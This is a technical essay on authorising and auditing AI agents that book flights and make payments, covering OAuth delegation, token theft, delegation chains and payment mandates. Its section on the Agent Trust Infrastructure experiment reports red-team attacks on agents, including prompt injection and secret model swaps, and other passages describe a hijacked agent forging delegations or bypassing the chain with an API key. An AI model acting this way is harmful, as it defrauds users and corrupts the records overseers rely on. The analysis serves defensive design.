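Much of the recent work on OAuth for agents instead removes the consent screen. If Ortega is travelling for work, the employer probably runs an identity provider, the system through which staff log in to all their applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how the provider can approve a connection between two of those applications. The OAuth working group has adopted this draft, and Parecki (2026) told the group in May that several implementers were building parts of it.

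After Ortega logs in, the assistant sends proof of the login to the employer's identity provider and asks for access to the agency. The provider checks its policy and returns a signed grant addressed to the agency's authorisation server. The assistant exchanges the grant there for an access token. The agency does not need to ask Ortega, but it can still refuse the request or allow less than the assistant asked for.

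Identity assertion grants give a company's identity provider a log of every connection it approved between applications. The provider can also stop issuing grants if an agent misbehaves. When two applications connect through an ordinary consent screen instead, the provider is not involved and has no record of the connection.

But the record now shows only that the employer's policy allowed the assistant to use the agency on Ortega's behalf, and that Ortega had logged in, perhaps that morning and for some other purpose. It doesn't show that Ortega wanted the assistant to book anything. This is probably fine for office software, because the data belongs to the employer anyway. A dispute over who pays for a plane ticket is harder to resolve, and the employer may have approved more than it realised.

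The record may also omit the agent, because the "act" field is optional in the grant and Parecki and colleagues leave the handling of "actor_token" to future specifications. They are wary of it because a program could combine a valid token for Ortega with a credential for an unrelated agent and get back a grant that overstates what the agent is entitled to do. They also warn against using the application's identity in place of the actor's.

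### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools and data sources, began without any authentication. According to Auth0 (2026), an identity company, a November 2025 update added identity assertion grants under the name Cross App Access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in force since July 2026, builds on OAuth 2.1. If the agency offered its booking system as an MCP tool, the assistant would follow the flow above, including PKCE, with some extra requirements.

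The most useful rule for accountability limits where a token works. The assistant must name the service it intends to call, both when it sends Ortega to the consent screen and when it redeems the code. The service must reject any token issued for another service, and must not pass on the tokens it receives. Without this rule, the agency could use the token the assistant sent it at Ortega's hotel-booking service, and the hotel's log would wrongly attribute the request to the assistant.

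The rules also change how applications are identified. MCP used to rely on dynamic registration, in which any program could register with an authorisation server and receive a client identifier. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation criticised this for producing large numbers of anonymous clients. MCP now discourages dynamic registration and prefers an identifier that is a web address, such as `https://assistant.example/client.json` in the example. The authorisation server fetches a description of the application from that address, and an investigator who later reads the log has at least a domain to start from.

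Agents often discover partway through a job that they need another permission. If the assistant has permission only to search and then tries to book, the agency returns an error that lists the missing scope, and the assistant can send Ortega back to the consent screen. Under the July rules, the assistant should request the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that it does not lose access halfway through. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a response to long tasks that span several systems. It is practical, but permissions tend to pile up. By the end of a long job, the token may allow much more than the last step needed, so if something goes wrong, the token in force at the time is weak evidence of what the user intended.

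MCP's authorisation rules leave two large gaps. First, authorisation is optional, and the rules do not cover tools that run as local programs on the user's own computer. Those tools take their credentials from the environment, often as an API key in a settings file. Second, MCP does not specify how the authorisation server works, so whether an agent appears in the "act" field depends on the authorisation server used.

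### Stolen tokens

Under MCP, agents present their tokens as bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy of a token can use it. If a thief copied the assistant's delegation token and bought a ticket with it, the agency's log would contain the same line as before, naming Ortega and assistant-7 even though neither was involved.

Hundreds of companies had this problem in August 2025, when intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data out of Salesforce accounts. The tokens connected the companies' customer records at Salesforce to Drift, a chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the copying lasted from 8 August until at least the 18th, and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

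The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted them, and the victims' logs attributed the activity to the Drift connection. Cloudflare, one of the victims, later reported that the intruder used the Salesloft integration's credentials to access its Salesforce account between 12 and 17 August, copied the text of customer support cases, and deleted the export job to hide the copying. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text and replaced them all.

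Deleting the jobs did not delete the event logs, so investigators could still reconstruct the queries. But they had to rely on details outside the token to separate the thief's requests from Drift's. Some requests came from network addresses that Drift had no reason to use, including exit points of the Tor anonymity network, and some carried user-agent strings typical of a homemade script. The logs would have been much harder to interpret if the thief had copied Drift's user-agent string and rented a machine from the same cloud provider. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by cancelling all of Drift's tokens.

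The usual technical remedy is to tie each token to a key. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (RFC 9449), does this in much the same way as the proof tokens for workloads. When the assistant requests an access token, it also sends its public key and a short statement signed with the matching private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token, in a field called "cnf". For every later request, the assistant signs a fresh statement like this one:

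```
"htm": "POST"
"htu": "https://api.agency.example/bookings"
"iat": 1796479320
"jti": "q9Lw..."
"ath": "fUHy..."
```

The first two fields are the method and address of the request, "iat" is the time, "jti" is a unique identifier that helps the agency reject a repeated copy, and "ath" is a hash of the access token. The agency verifies the signature with the public key that comes with the statement and checks that the key's hash matches the hash in the token.

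Hardt and colleagues say that servers should tie tokens to their senders, with DPoP or a similar method based on certificates, but do not require it. An application also has to check that the token it receives is tied to it. In the identity assertion flow, for example, a server that doesn't support DPoP may ignore the signed statement and issue an ordinary token, so Parecki and colleagues advise the application to look for the "cnf" field.

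DPoP might not have protected Drift's customers. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruders had taken the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. If Drift had stored its private keys there too, the intruders could have taken both. DPoP is much more useful when the private key is in hardware that does not export it, or when a token leaks without the key, for instance in a log pasted into a support ticket.

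Like a minimal Web Bot Auth signature, the DPoP statement leaves out the order. If the agency kept the statement, it could later show that the holder of the assistant's key had sent something to the booking page at 14:02, but not what the holder had sent.

Token theft has become common enough that NIST finalised guidelines on 15 September 2026 to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, addressed US government agencies and the cloud companies that serve them. The three dangers in its title need different defences. The issuer's signature on a token prevents forgery. Tying the token to a key makes a stolen copy useless, as long as the key is safe. OAuth's only protection against misuse by the rightful holder, such as an assistant that buys the wrong ticket with a valid token,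 is to keep the token's scope narrow and its lifetime short.

### Giving the user a delegation token

In all these designs, the evidence of Ortega's consent comes from a server that belongs to the agency or an employer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the user instead. Its framework extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, and uses three tokens. One identifies the user and comes from an ordinary login provider. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and known limitations. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long.

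Ortega could then give the assistant one delegation token to present to several agencies, each of which could check it. If one agency later claimed that Ortega had approved business-class fares, the token would be evidence written by someone other than the agency.

South, Marro and colleagues also want to turn instructions in ordinary language into permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect. I expect most of the trouble here, because a word like "cheap" has to become a number. If a language model does the translation and writes $4,000 instead of $400, the delegation token will record the wrong limit. Somebody has to read the result before it takes effect, and most people do not read consent screens now.

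The OpenID Foundation's paper, which South edited nine months later, focuses more on what companies can do today. It concludes that OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent operates inside one organisation's systems while its user is present. It expresses less confidence in OAuth 2.1 for agents that cross company boundaries, work for hours unattended or serve several people at once. An agent in a group chat might take instructions from five colleagues with different permissions, but a token with one "sub" field could name only one of them. The paper finds no popular protocol that supports this arrangement.

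The paper also predicts that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex. The agency could then have an accurate record that Ortega clicked Allow, but very little evidence of what Ortega had agreed to. Asking for broad permission in advance would reduce the number of clicks but give the agent permissions that most of its tasks do not need.

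Some agents don't use OAuth at all. An assistant that operates Ortega's browser, as Perplexity's Comet can, is able to use the agency's website through Ortega's existing login, so the agency's server never issues the assistant a token.

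## Delegation through several agents and organisations

Ortega's booking passes through three agents, and so far the "act" field has named only one. It can hold the others too. Suppose for now that the airline accepts tokens from the agency's authorisation server. Before each call, the calling agent exchanges the token it received for one addressed to the next service, and the server adds that agent's name. The three tokens would include these fields:

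```
Assistant calls the agency's agent
  "sub": "m.ortega"
  "aud": "https://api.agency.example"
  "act": {"sub": "assistant-7"}

Agency's agent calls the airline's agent
  "sub": "m.ortega"
  "aud": "https://agent.airline.example"
  "act": {"sub": "agency-agent",
          "act": {"sub": "assistant-7"}}

Airline's agent calls the airline's booking system
  "sub": "m.ortega"
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example"
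  "act": {"sub": "airline-agent",
          "act": {"sub": "agency-agent",
                  "act": {"sub": "assistant-7"}}}
```

The outermost name is the agent making the call, and the most deeply nested is the agent that acted first. The airline can copy this ordered list, called the delegation chain, into its log.

Jones and colleagues require the airline's booking system to use only the token's main fields and the current actor, here the airline's own agent, when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the airline had caught assistant-7 in a fraud last week, its booking system could record that assistant-7 was involved but, under the standard, could not refuse the booking for that reason.

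An investigator can still use the names, but they don't show what each agent was allowed to do. The list would look the same whether the assistant passed on all three of Ortega's limits or none.

### Authority may only narrow

Most designs for longer chains share one rule. Let S(*i*) be the set of actions permitted at hop *i*. Then for every hop,

S(*i*+1) ⊆ S(*i*),

which means that an agent can pass on all of its authority or part of it, but never more than it has. In the flight case, each set contains the tickets that the next party may sell:

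| Hop | Valid chain | Invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| S(1): assistant to agency's agent | Economy, refundable, under $400 | Economy, refundable, under $400 |
| S(2): agency's agent to airline's agent | Economy, refundable, under $350, on Friday | Any ticket under $2,000 on Friday |
| S(3): airline's agent to booking system | A refundable economy seat on the 9:15 for $312 | A non-refundable business seat on the 9:15 for $1,900 |

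In the valid chain each set lies inside the one above it, so the $312 seat is also within what the assistant asked for. The other chain breaks at the second hop, where the agency's agent dropped two limits and raised the third, so the set grew to include tickets that S(1) excludes. Deleting a word such as "refundable" adds authority, even though it looks like a simplification.

If the airline compared only the last two hops of the invalid chain, it would find nothing wrong, because a $1,900 seat is within the $2,000 limit. It has to see the limits at every hop, which nested "act" fields do not carry.

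The rule also preserves only the limits set at the start. If the assistant's token allows `flights:book` with no narrower limit, each agent can pass on `flights:book` unchanged, and an agent can buy the $1,900 ticket with a valid chain.

Lists of scopes are easy to compare, but conditions can be very hard to compare. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, adds a record of the permission granted at each hop, which can include a short program in the policy language Rego. The draft requires software to check that scopes never widen, but only recommends the same check for policies, because for some policy languages no program can always decide whether one policy permits only what another permits. The service may instead rely on the authorisation server's signature as evidence that the server made the comparison.

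Their own example shows how easily people get this wrong. The policy at one hop allows only an action called "cart_op", and the policy at the next allows only an "inventory_check" on item 123. Taken literally, these policies give the second agent a permission that the first never had.

### A server at each hop, or none

With token exchange, the agency's agent must get a new token from the authorisation server before it calls the airline. The server can compare the requested permissions with the old ones and refuse to add any. The server has to be online at every hop, and everybody has to trust it because it alone writes the delegation chain, but it also has a log of every delegation.

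Transaction tokens apply a similar idea inside one company. A booking request that reaches the airline may trigger calls to separate programs for fares, seats and payment. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the system that receives the request exchanges the incoming access token for a signed transaction token that lasts minutes at most. This token records the user's identity and chosen details of the original call, such as the cabin class, and every program that handles the request receives it. If an intruder took over the seat program and changed economy to business in the token, the next program would find that the signature no longer matched.

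Each company, or other "trust domain", has exactly one token service, which all its programs must trust. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on this draft, which it planned to submit for final review in December 2026.

In the basic design, programs can pass the same token along, which hides any agents among them. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from October, has each agent request a replacement token before it calls the next program. The replacement names the agent that started the job and the latest agent, and it adds one to a count of hops. Its scope can narrow but cannot widen. The "act" field never changes, unlike in ordinary token exchange, so an investigator has to know which convention the company follows.

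If an agent skips the replacement, the record is stale: its hop count is too low and the latest agent is missing. Raut therefore requires replacement wherever a company bases decisions on those fields. A program that receives a stale token could detect the problem by separately checking who is calling, because the token would name someone else.

The alternative is to let whoever holds a token narrow it, without contacting a server. Google researchers published a well-known method in 2014 and called the tokens macaroons. It uses HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Suppose the agency issues a macaroon to Ortega's assistant and keeps the secret key *k*. The assistant adds two restrictions:

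σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, "token 8841")
σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "cabin = economy")
σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "price < 400")

The agency computes σ₀ and gives it to the assistant. The assistant computes σ₁ and σ₂, then passes on the text of both restrictions with only σ₂. The next agent can add a third restriction by using σ₂ as the key, but it cannot remove the price limit, because that would require σ₁, which it cannot compute from σ₂. When the token returns to the agency's booking service, the service recomputes the values from *k* and checks that the final one matches. All the restrictions apply together, so each new one can only shrink the set of permitted tickets, and nobody has to compare two policies.

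Anyone who can check a macaroon can also make one, because both require *k*. If the agency shared *k* with the airline, a macaroon with no price limit could have come from either company. The shared secret in mutual TLS has the same weakness.

Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. Each added block of restrictions contains a new public key, and the holder signs the next block with the matching private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole token. But each key pair is normally used only once, so a verifier can tell that somebody added "price < 400" but not who. UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) suits accountability better because every party has a lasting key pair. The sender signs each delegation, which contains the decentralised identifiers of both sender and recipient.

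*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings this approach to OAuth. The authorisation server issues the assistant a delegation token containing a public key that the assistant supplied. The assistant can then use the matching private key to sign narrower tokens for other agents to present. Each narrower token must contain its parent token and expire no later than the parent, and an optional counter limits the length of the chain. Services can publish which permissions they need from other services, so the assistant could find out in advance which permissions the agency will need at the airline.

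| Method | Who must be online when an agent delegates | Who can check the token | Whether it names each delegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorisation server | Anyone with the server's public key | If the server keeps earlier names |
| Transaction tokens, as Raut extends them | The company's token service | Programs inside that company | If every agent requests a replacement |
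| Macaroons | Nobody | Holders of the secret key | No |
| Biscuit | Nobody | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Not by default |
| UCAN | Nobody | Anyone, using the parties' public keys | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' tokens | Nobody, after the first token | Anyone with the server's public key | By its key |

Working without a server is faster and avoids a single point of failure, but it leaves no central log of the delegations. If the airline discards the token after the booking, Ortega may be unable to recover the chain.

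### How a chain can mislead

A correctly signed chain may record a delegation that never happened. Suppose an intruder controls the agency's agent while it handles trips for Ortega and for another customer, Lind. The agent sends the authorisation server Ortega's token along with the credential of a hotel agent that worked only for Lind. RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that these two genuine credentials belong to the same job, so the server may issue a token in which the hotel agent acts for Ortega. The "may_act" field would prevent this if Ortega's token listed the permitted agents and the hotel agent was not among them. But the field is optional, and because it names agents rather than jobs, the server could still issue the false token if Ortega had used the same hotel agent for another trip.

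If an agent deletes or reorders names inside a signed token, the signature breaks. But the server that writes the next token can leave out or reorder names, by accident or on purpose, and its signature will still be valid. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding signed evidence from earlier hops, so that the airline does not have to trust the latest issuer to have kept the list intact.

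Liu and colleagues have the authorisation server sign a separate record for each hop. For the agency's delegation to the airline's agent, it might contain:

```
"delegator_id": "wit://agency.example/sha256.aaa..."
"delegatee_id": "wit://airline.example/sha256.bbb..."
"delegation_timestamp": 1796479325
"root_evidence_ref": "ortega-consent-8841"
"delegated_policy": (economy, refundable, under $350, as code)
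"delegator_signature": (made by the agency's agent)
"as_signature": (made by the authorisation server)
```

The service checks that the agent receiving authority in one record is the agent giving it in the next, and that the times are in order. If a server dropped a record from the middle, the names would no longer match. Dropping the earliest record causes no mismatch, so the service should also confirm that the first delegator held a token from the user.

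The delegator's signature is the most valuable field for Ortega because it would stop the agency from denying what limits its agent sent to the airline. The signature is optional, and without it a dishonest or hacked authorisation server could invent the whole delegation step. The draft will expire on 8 December 2026 unless its authors renew it, and no working group has adopted it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives every job one identifier that stays the same. In the stronger version of the design, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a running hash ties that step to the earlier ones. A step borrowed from Lind's trip should then fail, because it has a different identifier and history. The weaker version relies on trusting the authorisation server. In both versions, a company chooses whether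 a token discloses the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent, which makes six combinations. The agency may prefer not to tell the airline which assistants its customers use, but an airline that sees only the current agent cannot base decisions on the earlier ones. Prasad and colleagues, unlike Jones and colleagues, want to allow such decisions.

They also offer an optional acknowledgement, which a recipient signs to accept responsibility for a particular request. If the agency's agent had signed one for Ortega's order, the agency could hardly claim that the order never arrived.

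Chains also handle branching poorly. For example, the agency's agent might send forty helpers to compare fares and combine their answers into one order. Liu and colleagues cover only straight chains and leave merging paths to later work. Prasad and colleagues represent branches as separate tokens, which an investigator has to piece together afterwards. Size also limits how long a chain can be. Each of Liu and colleagues' records adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the recommended maximum of five hops could use up to 5 KB, and many web servers accept only 8 KB of headers.

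None of this helps if one request is made outside the delegation chain. The agency's agent might receive a carefully restricted token from the assistant and then call the airline with the agency's ordinary API key. The airline's log would then record a booking by the agency, but not the involvement of Ortega or assistant-7. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement for the WIMSE group, warns about a similar case in which the agent can also use its principal's credentials or a saved login. A valid chain then establishes what the agent was allowed to do, but not that it used that permission for the purchase. The remedy is to give agents no other credentials and have services refuse such credentials from agents, which requires the services to recognise when a caller is an agent.

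### Between companies that share no issuer

In practice the airline has its own authorisation server and no reason to accept tokens from the agency's. Liu and colleagues solve this with a grant much like the one an employer's identity provider issues. The agency's server signs a grant that contains the chain and is addressed to the airline's server. The airline's agent presents the grant to that server, which checks the chain, confirms that the permissions have not grown and issues a local token. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can use a transaction token to obtain such a grant, so that a job already in progress can continue at another company.

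The airline's server still has to trust the agency's signing key. Liu and colleagues say in one passage that services should check each record with the key of the server that issued it, but in another that the receiving server should re-sign earlier records with its own key. If it re-signed them, the airline's server would be vouching for what the agency delegated, and in a dispute the agency could reasonably object that its opponent had written the evidence. The agency's original signatures are therefore worth keeping.

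The user's original identifier may also be replaced when a request passes between companies. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the "sub" field to contain the user's identifier at the service that owns the data, so that the service need not look it up. The airline's server would translate Ortega's agency account into an airline account, perhaps by matching an email address. But Ortega may not have an airline account, and two people can share an email address. An optional second field records the user's identifier on the agent's side, which would let an investigator match the two companies' logs.

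All of this assumes that the two companies already have an arrangement. Reece considers agents from many organisations that have no arrangement with one another, and identifies two problems. The first is obtaining a stranger's public keys, a technical problem that publishing the keys at a known address would solve. The second is establishing that the keys belong to the real agency and not to a fraudster with a similar domain name, which always requires an initial act of trust. Companies can take more care over this step when more money is at stake, and they need to do it only once, because the agency can later use its old key to sign its new one.

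Reece also wants the airline to check a chain without contacting the agency during the booking. A call would add delay, make the airline depend on the agency's server being up, and reveal to the agency each use of the authority. According to Reece, no widely used mechanism lets one company check a narrowing chain from another without such a call while also supporting cancellation and an audit across both companies.

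### Cancelling work in progress

Suppose Ortega presses Cancel at 14:01, while the agency's helpers are still searching. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, cancelling the original permission invalidates every token derived from it. An agent can also cancel a single hop, which stops every agent further down that branch. If the agency's server revokes just one helper's token, that helper stops and the others continue.

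But the airline has to find out about a cancellation. It can ask the issuing server about each token, receive notices, or accept only tokens that expire quickly. Liu and colleagues recommend lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes. If the airline relies on expiry alone and the agency's agent got a 15-minute token at 14:00, the agent could still buy the ticket at 14:14, even after a cancellation. A transaction token can extend the delay because it may outlast the access token that a program exchanged for it.

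A macaroon or Biscuit doesn't record what Ortega did after an agent passed it on, so an airline that checks it without contacting a server can miss a cancellation. Reece suggests that the airline keep a signed local copy of the cancellation list and set a maximum age for it. If the list is too old, the airline should refuse the request. A ten-minute-old list is probably good enough for a fare search, but the airline should check with the issuer before selling a ticket that nobody can cancel.

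Another of Liu and colleagues' rules requires a service to treat the whole chain as invalid if any agent in it has a revoked identifier or an expired key. Agents on SPIRE get new keys within the hour, and a helper may shut down seconds after passing on its part of the job. A strict service could then reject a legitimate booking because an honest agent earlier in the chain had finished its work and shut down.

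Cancellation doesn't reverse a completed purchase. To determine whether the agent bought the ticket before or after 14:01, an investigator needs reliable times for both the cancellation and the purchase. Liu and colleagues keep the old delegation records so that investigators can reconstruct such events.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Most of these proposals come without experiments. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) is an exception. Nguyen and Husain built a checkpoint that sits outside the language model and tested it in a simulated group of eight organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with the others, so they need no common authority. When a request arrives, the checkpoint verifies the sender's signature and certificate, then compares the receiving agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing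 instructions) with approved versions. Further rules apply whenever an agent reads or writes data, and a signed log records each action they allow.

Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack against agents driven by five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The share stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with every check on, while success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same (91% and 92%). For three of the attacks, they inferred some of the intermediate figures rather than measuring them, but the 11 measured throughout show a similar rise, from 40% to 80%. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

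The average conceals large differences between attacks. The checkpoint stopped every secret swap of the agent's model, while the undefended system stopped none. Both systems stopped about half of the prompt injections, in which text that an agent reads steers it away from its principal's wishes. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the undefended figures may not hold for newer models. The results for the certificate and configuration checks should hold better, since these checks don't depend on what the model decides.

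The evidence on delegation is much thinner. The checkpoint stopped 71% of unauthorised requests from one organisation to change another's records, up from 16%. It did so with a rule that refuses all such changes, authorised or not. An airline with this rule could not sell Ortega a ticket through the agency, because a booking changes the airline's records. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents can pass on limited authority safely.

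Nguyen and Husain also acknowledge that their simulation checks an agent's configuration only where a request first enters the group. Agents that the request reaches later, including those in other organisations, "are not checked again". When a request passes between organisations, the only entry check is whether the receiving organisation has cut off the sending one. In the flight case, the checkpoint would examine the first agent and let the request continue to an agency or airline agent whose instructions someone had changed that morning. They say a real deployment should repeat the checks at every hop. The software they released requires a signed report of the caller's configuration when the caller's identity token lists an approved configuration, but their results come from the simulation, not that software.

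The simulation used no delegation tokens, because all eight organisations ran in a single process and one checkpoint could monitor every call. The log records which agent made a request and which model carried it out, but not yet who delegated to whom.

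## Signed records of what the user approved

A delegation chain cannot restore limits that the first token left out. The scope `flights:book` omits everything Ortega cared about: the fare, the cabin and the right to a refund. The first record has to include these to settle the dispute.

### The same permission in more detail

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that a scope is good enough for reading someone's profile but cannot express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their extension to OAuth, now an IETF standard, adds a parameter for such details. Here is the assistant's request as a scope:

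```
scope=flights:book
```

And here is a request for the permission Ortega meant to give:

```
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "https://agency.example/flight-booking",
  "locations": ["https://api.agency.example/bookings"],
  "actions": ["book"],
  "cabin": "economy",
  "refundable": true,
  "max_fare": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "399.99"}
}]
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the request may contain. The standard suggests a few fields that suit any service, including "locations" and "actions", but the agency would have to define the last three itself.

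The $1,900 business ticket and a $390 non-refundable economy ticket both fit the scope, but neither fits the detailed request. The agency's authorisation server requests Ortega's consent to these details and passes them to the booking service, usually inside the signed token, so the service can refuse the business ticket before anyone pays. The server must also reject any field it does not recognise, so if the agency had never defined "refundable", the server would return an error instead of ignoring the limit.

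The drawback is that every service defines its own types. One agency may write "cabin" where another writes "service_class", and Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives software no way to look up the definitions. Developers have to agree on them separately. The request also normally travels through the user's browser, where the user could alter it. If such tampering is a concern, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the application to protect the request, for instance by signing it.

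As with a scope, the evidence of consent comes from the agency's own server. Liu and colleagues propose that the server add a signed record of what the screen displayed and how the user confirmed it. This would help to show whether the screen ever showed Ortega the word "non-refundable", but the seller would still be vouching for the buyer's consent.

### Payment mandates when the user is present

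A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to do, and somebody other than the seller can sign it. The main example comes from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for the money.

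If the agency is the merchant and Ortega is at the screen, a purchase goes like this:

1. The assistant picks a flight. The agency returns a checkout, which lists the ticket and its price, and signs it.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates and puts a hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to Ortega, who confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The surface then signs both mandates. It has to run on ordinary program code, because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker.
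4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to Ortega's digital wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the agency. The agency checks that the hash matches its own checkout, then takes payment through its processor.

| Document | Who signs it | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The agency | The assistant | The ticket, the price and any terms the agency includes |
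| Checkout mandate | Ortega's key, or the assistant's provider | The agency | The signed checkout and its hash |
| Payment mandate | Ortega's key, or the assistant's provider | The wallet, the payment processor and possibly the card network | The payee, the amount, the card and the same hash |

The card network can therefore see that Ortega's card is paying the agency $1,900, but not that the ticket is in business class or that Ortega cannot cancel it. If Ortega complains, the agency or the assistant can produce the checkout, and the network can hash it to confirm that it belongs to this payment. (Booking details are easy to guess, so an outsider might try hashing every likely ticket until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring a random element in the agency's signature.)

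This record makes it hard for users to deny what they approved. If Ortega's fingerprint approved a checkout for a $1,900 business ticket, Ortega can hardly claim to have asked for economy. If the agency later adds a cancellation fee, the checkout will no longer match the record. But AP2 does not specify what a checkout must contain, so the checkout includes refund terms only if the agency or the shopping protocol it uses adds them.

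The strength of the evidence also depends on whose key signed the record. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the key tied to that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user confirms. The second is easier to set up, and the sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use it. However, the evidence of Ortega's consent then comes from the assistant's provider, whose own software may be at fault.

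### When the user is away

Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added purchases in the user's absence. Ortega might tell the assistant to book once the fare drops below $400, and then go to bed. There is no checkout to approve yet, so Ortega approves two "open" mandates that contain limits. The payment one might include:

```
"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1"
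"constraints": [
  {"type": "payment.amount_range",
   "currency": "USD", "max": 39999},
  {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
   "allowed": [the agency]},
  {"type": "payment.reference",
   "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo..."}]
"cnf": (the assistant's public key)
"exp": 1796522520
```

The amount is in cents. The third constraint ties the mandate to the matching open checkout mandate, and "cnf" ensures that only the assistant can use it.

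When a suitable fare appears, the assistant fills in "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. It sends each one with the open mandate it is based on. The wallet compares the amount with the limit, so it would not release $1,900, and Ortega would wake up with no ticket but also no charge to dispute.

The cabin and refund requirements are harder to specify. AP2's built-in checkout constraints cover only which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy, by item number. That works for a pair of trainers, but for a flight the assistant would have to list every acceptable fare in advance, and the list would miss any fare the airline released overnight. If the mandate limits only the price and the merchant, a non-refundable $390 ticket is valid.

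Anyone can define a new constraint, such as "refundable", by publishing its fields and the rule for checking it. A merchant that doesn't know the constraint must treat it as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This is the right default, but it makes the agent less useful when the user is asleep. The agency would also be checking its own compliance, because the merchant checks the checkout constraints and the wallet checks only the payment constraints. If the agency ignored the refund condition, the sale would go through, and the signed mandate would help Ortega only after the sale.

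Confusing the units of a limit can also be expensive. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example below it uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a wallet's developers followed the example, the wallet would treat a $400 limit, written as 40000, as a $40,000 limit.

### Mastercard, Visa and actual use

Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is closely related to AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it in March as a joint project with Google. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, it has three layers. The card issuer signs a credential that links the customer to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs the limits, which last about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase and up to 30 days for an agent working alone. An agent working alone also signs what it did. Because the chain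 starts with the card issuer, the assistant's provider does not have to vouch for its customer's identity.

Visa started with a different problem, how a merchant can tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, announced with Cloudflare in October 2025, the agent signs its web requests much as in Web Bot Auth and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. This identifies the agent but does not show what the user allowed. Visa handles spending limits in a companion programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, where it enforces the user's conditions itself. An agency that wanted evidence of Ortega's limits would probably have to get it from Visa, whereas under AP2 or Verifiable Intent the agency could keep a signed copy.

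These schemes have many backers, but there is much less evidence of everyday use. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers, and its documentation still describes truly agent-driven purchases as coming "in the near future". Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes a draft, version 0.1. Fourez said Mastercard would build VI into Agent Pay, its payment service for agents, within months.

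The designs may converge. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing specifications from both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard, because there probably won't be one.

### Which disputes a mandate decides

The table assumes that Ortega's own key signed the mandate and that the agency recognises constraints on cabin and refunds.

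| What went wrong | Does the mandate decide it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant bought business class although the mandate allowed only economy | Yes. The purchase broke a signed limit, and the agency should have refused it |
| Ortega approved the business ticket and regretted it | Yes. The approved checkout names the ticket |
| The agency changed the terms after Ortega approved them | Yes. The hashes no longer match |
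| Ortega asked for something "cheap" and the assistant wrote "under $2,000" | No. The mandate shows only that Ortega approved $2,000 |
| The agency's agent ordered the wrong fare from the airline | No. The mandate covers the sale to Ortega, not the agency's order |

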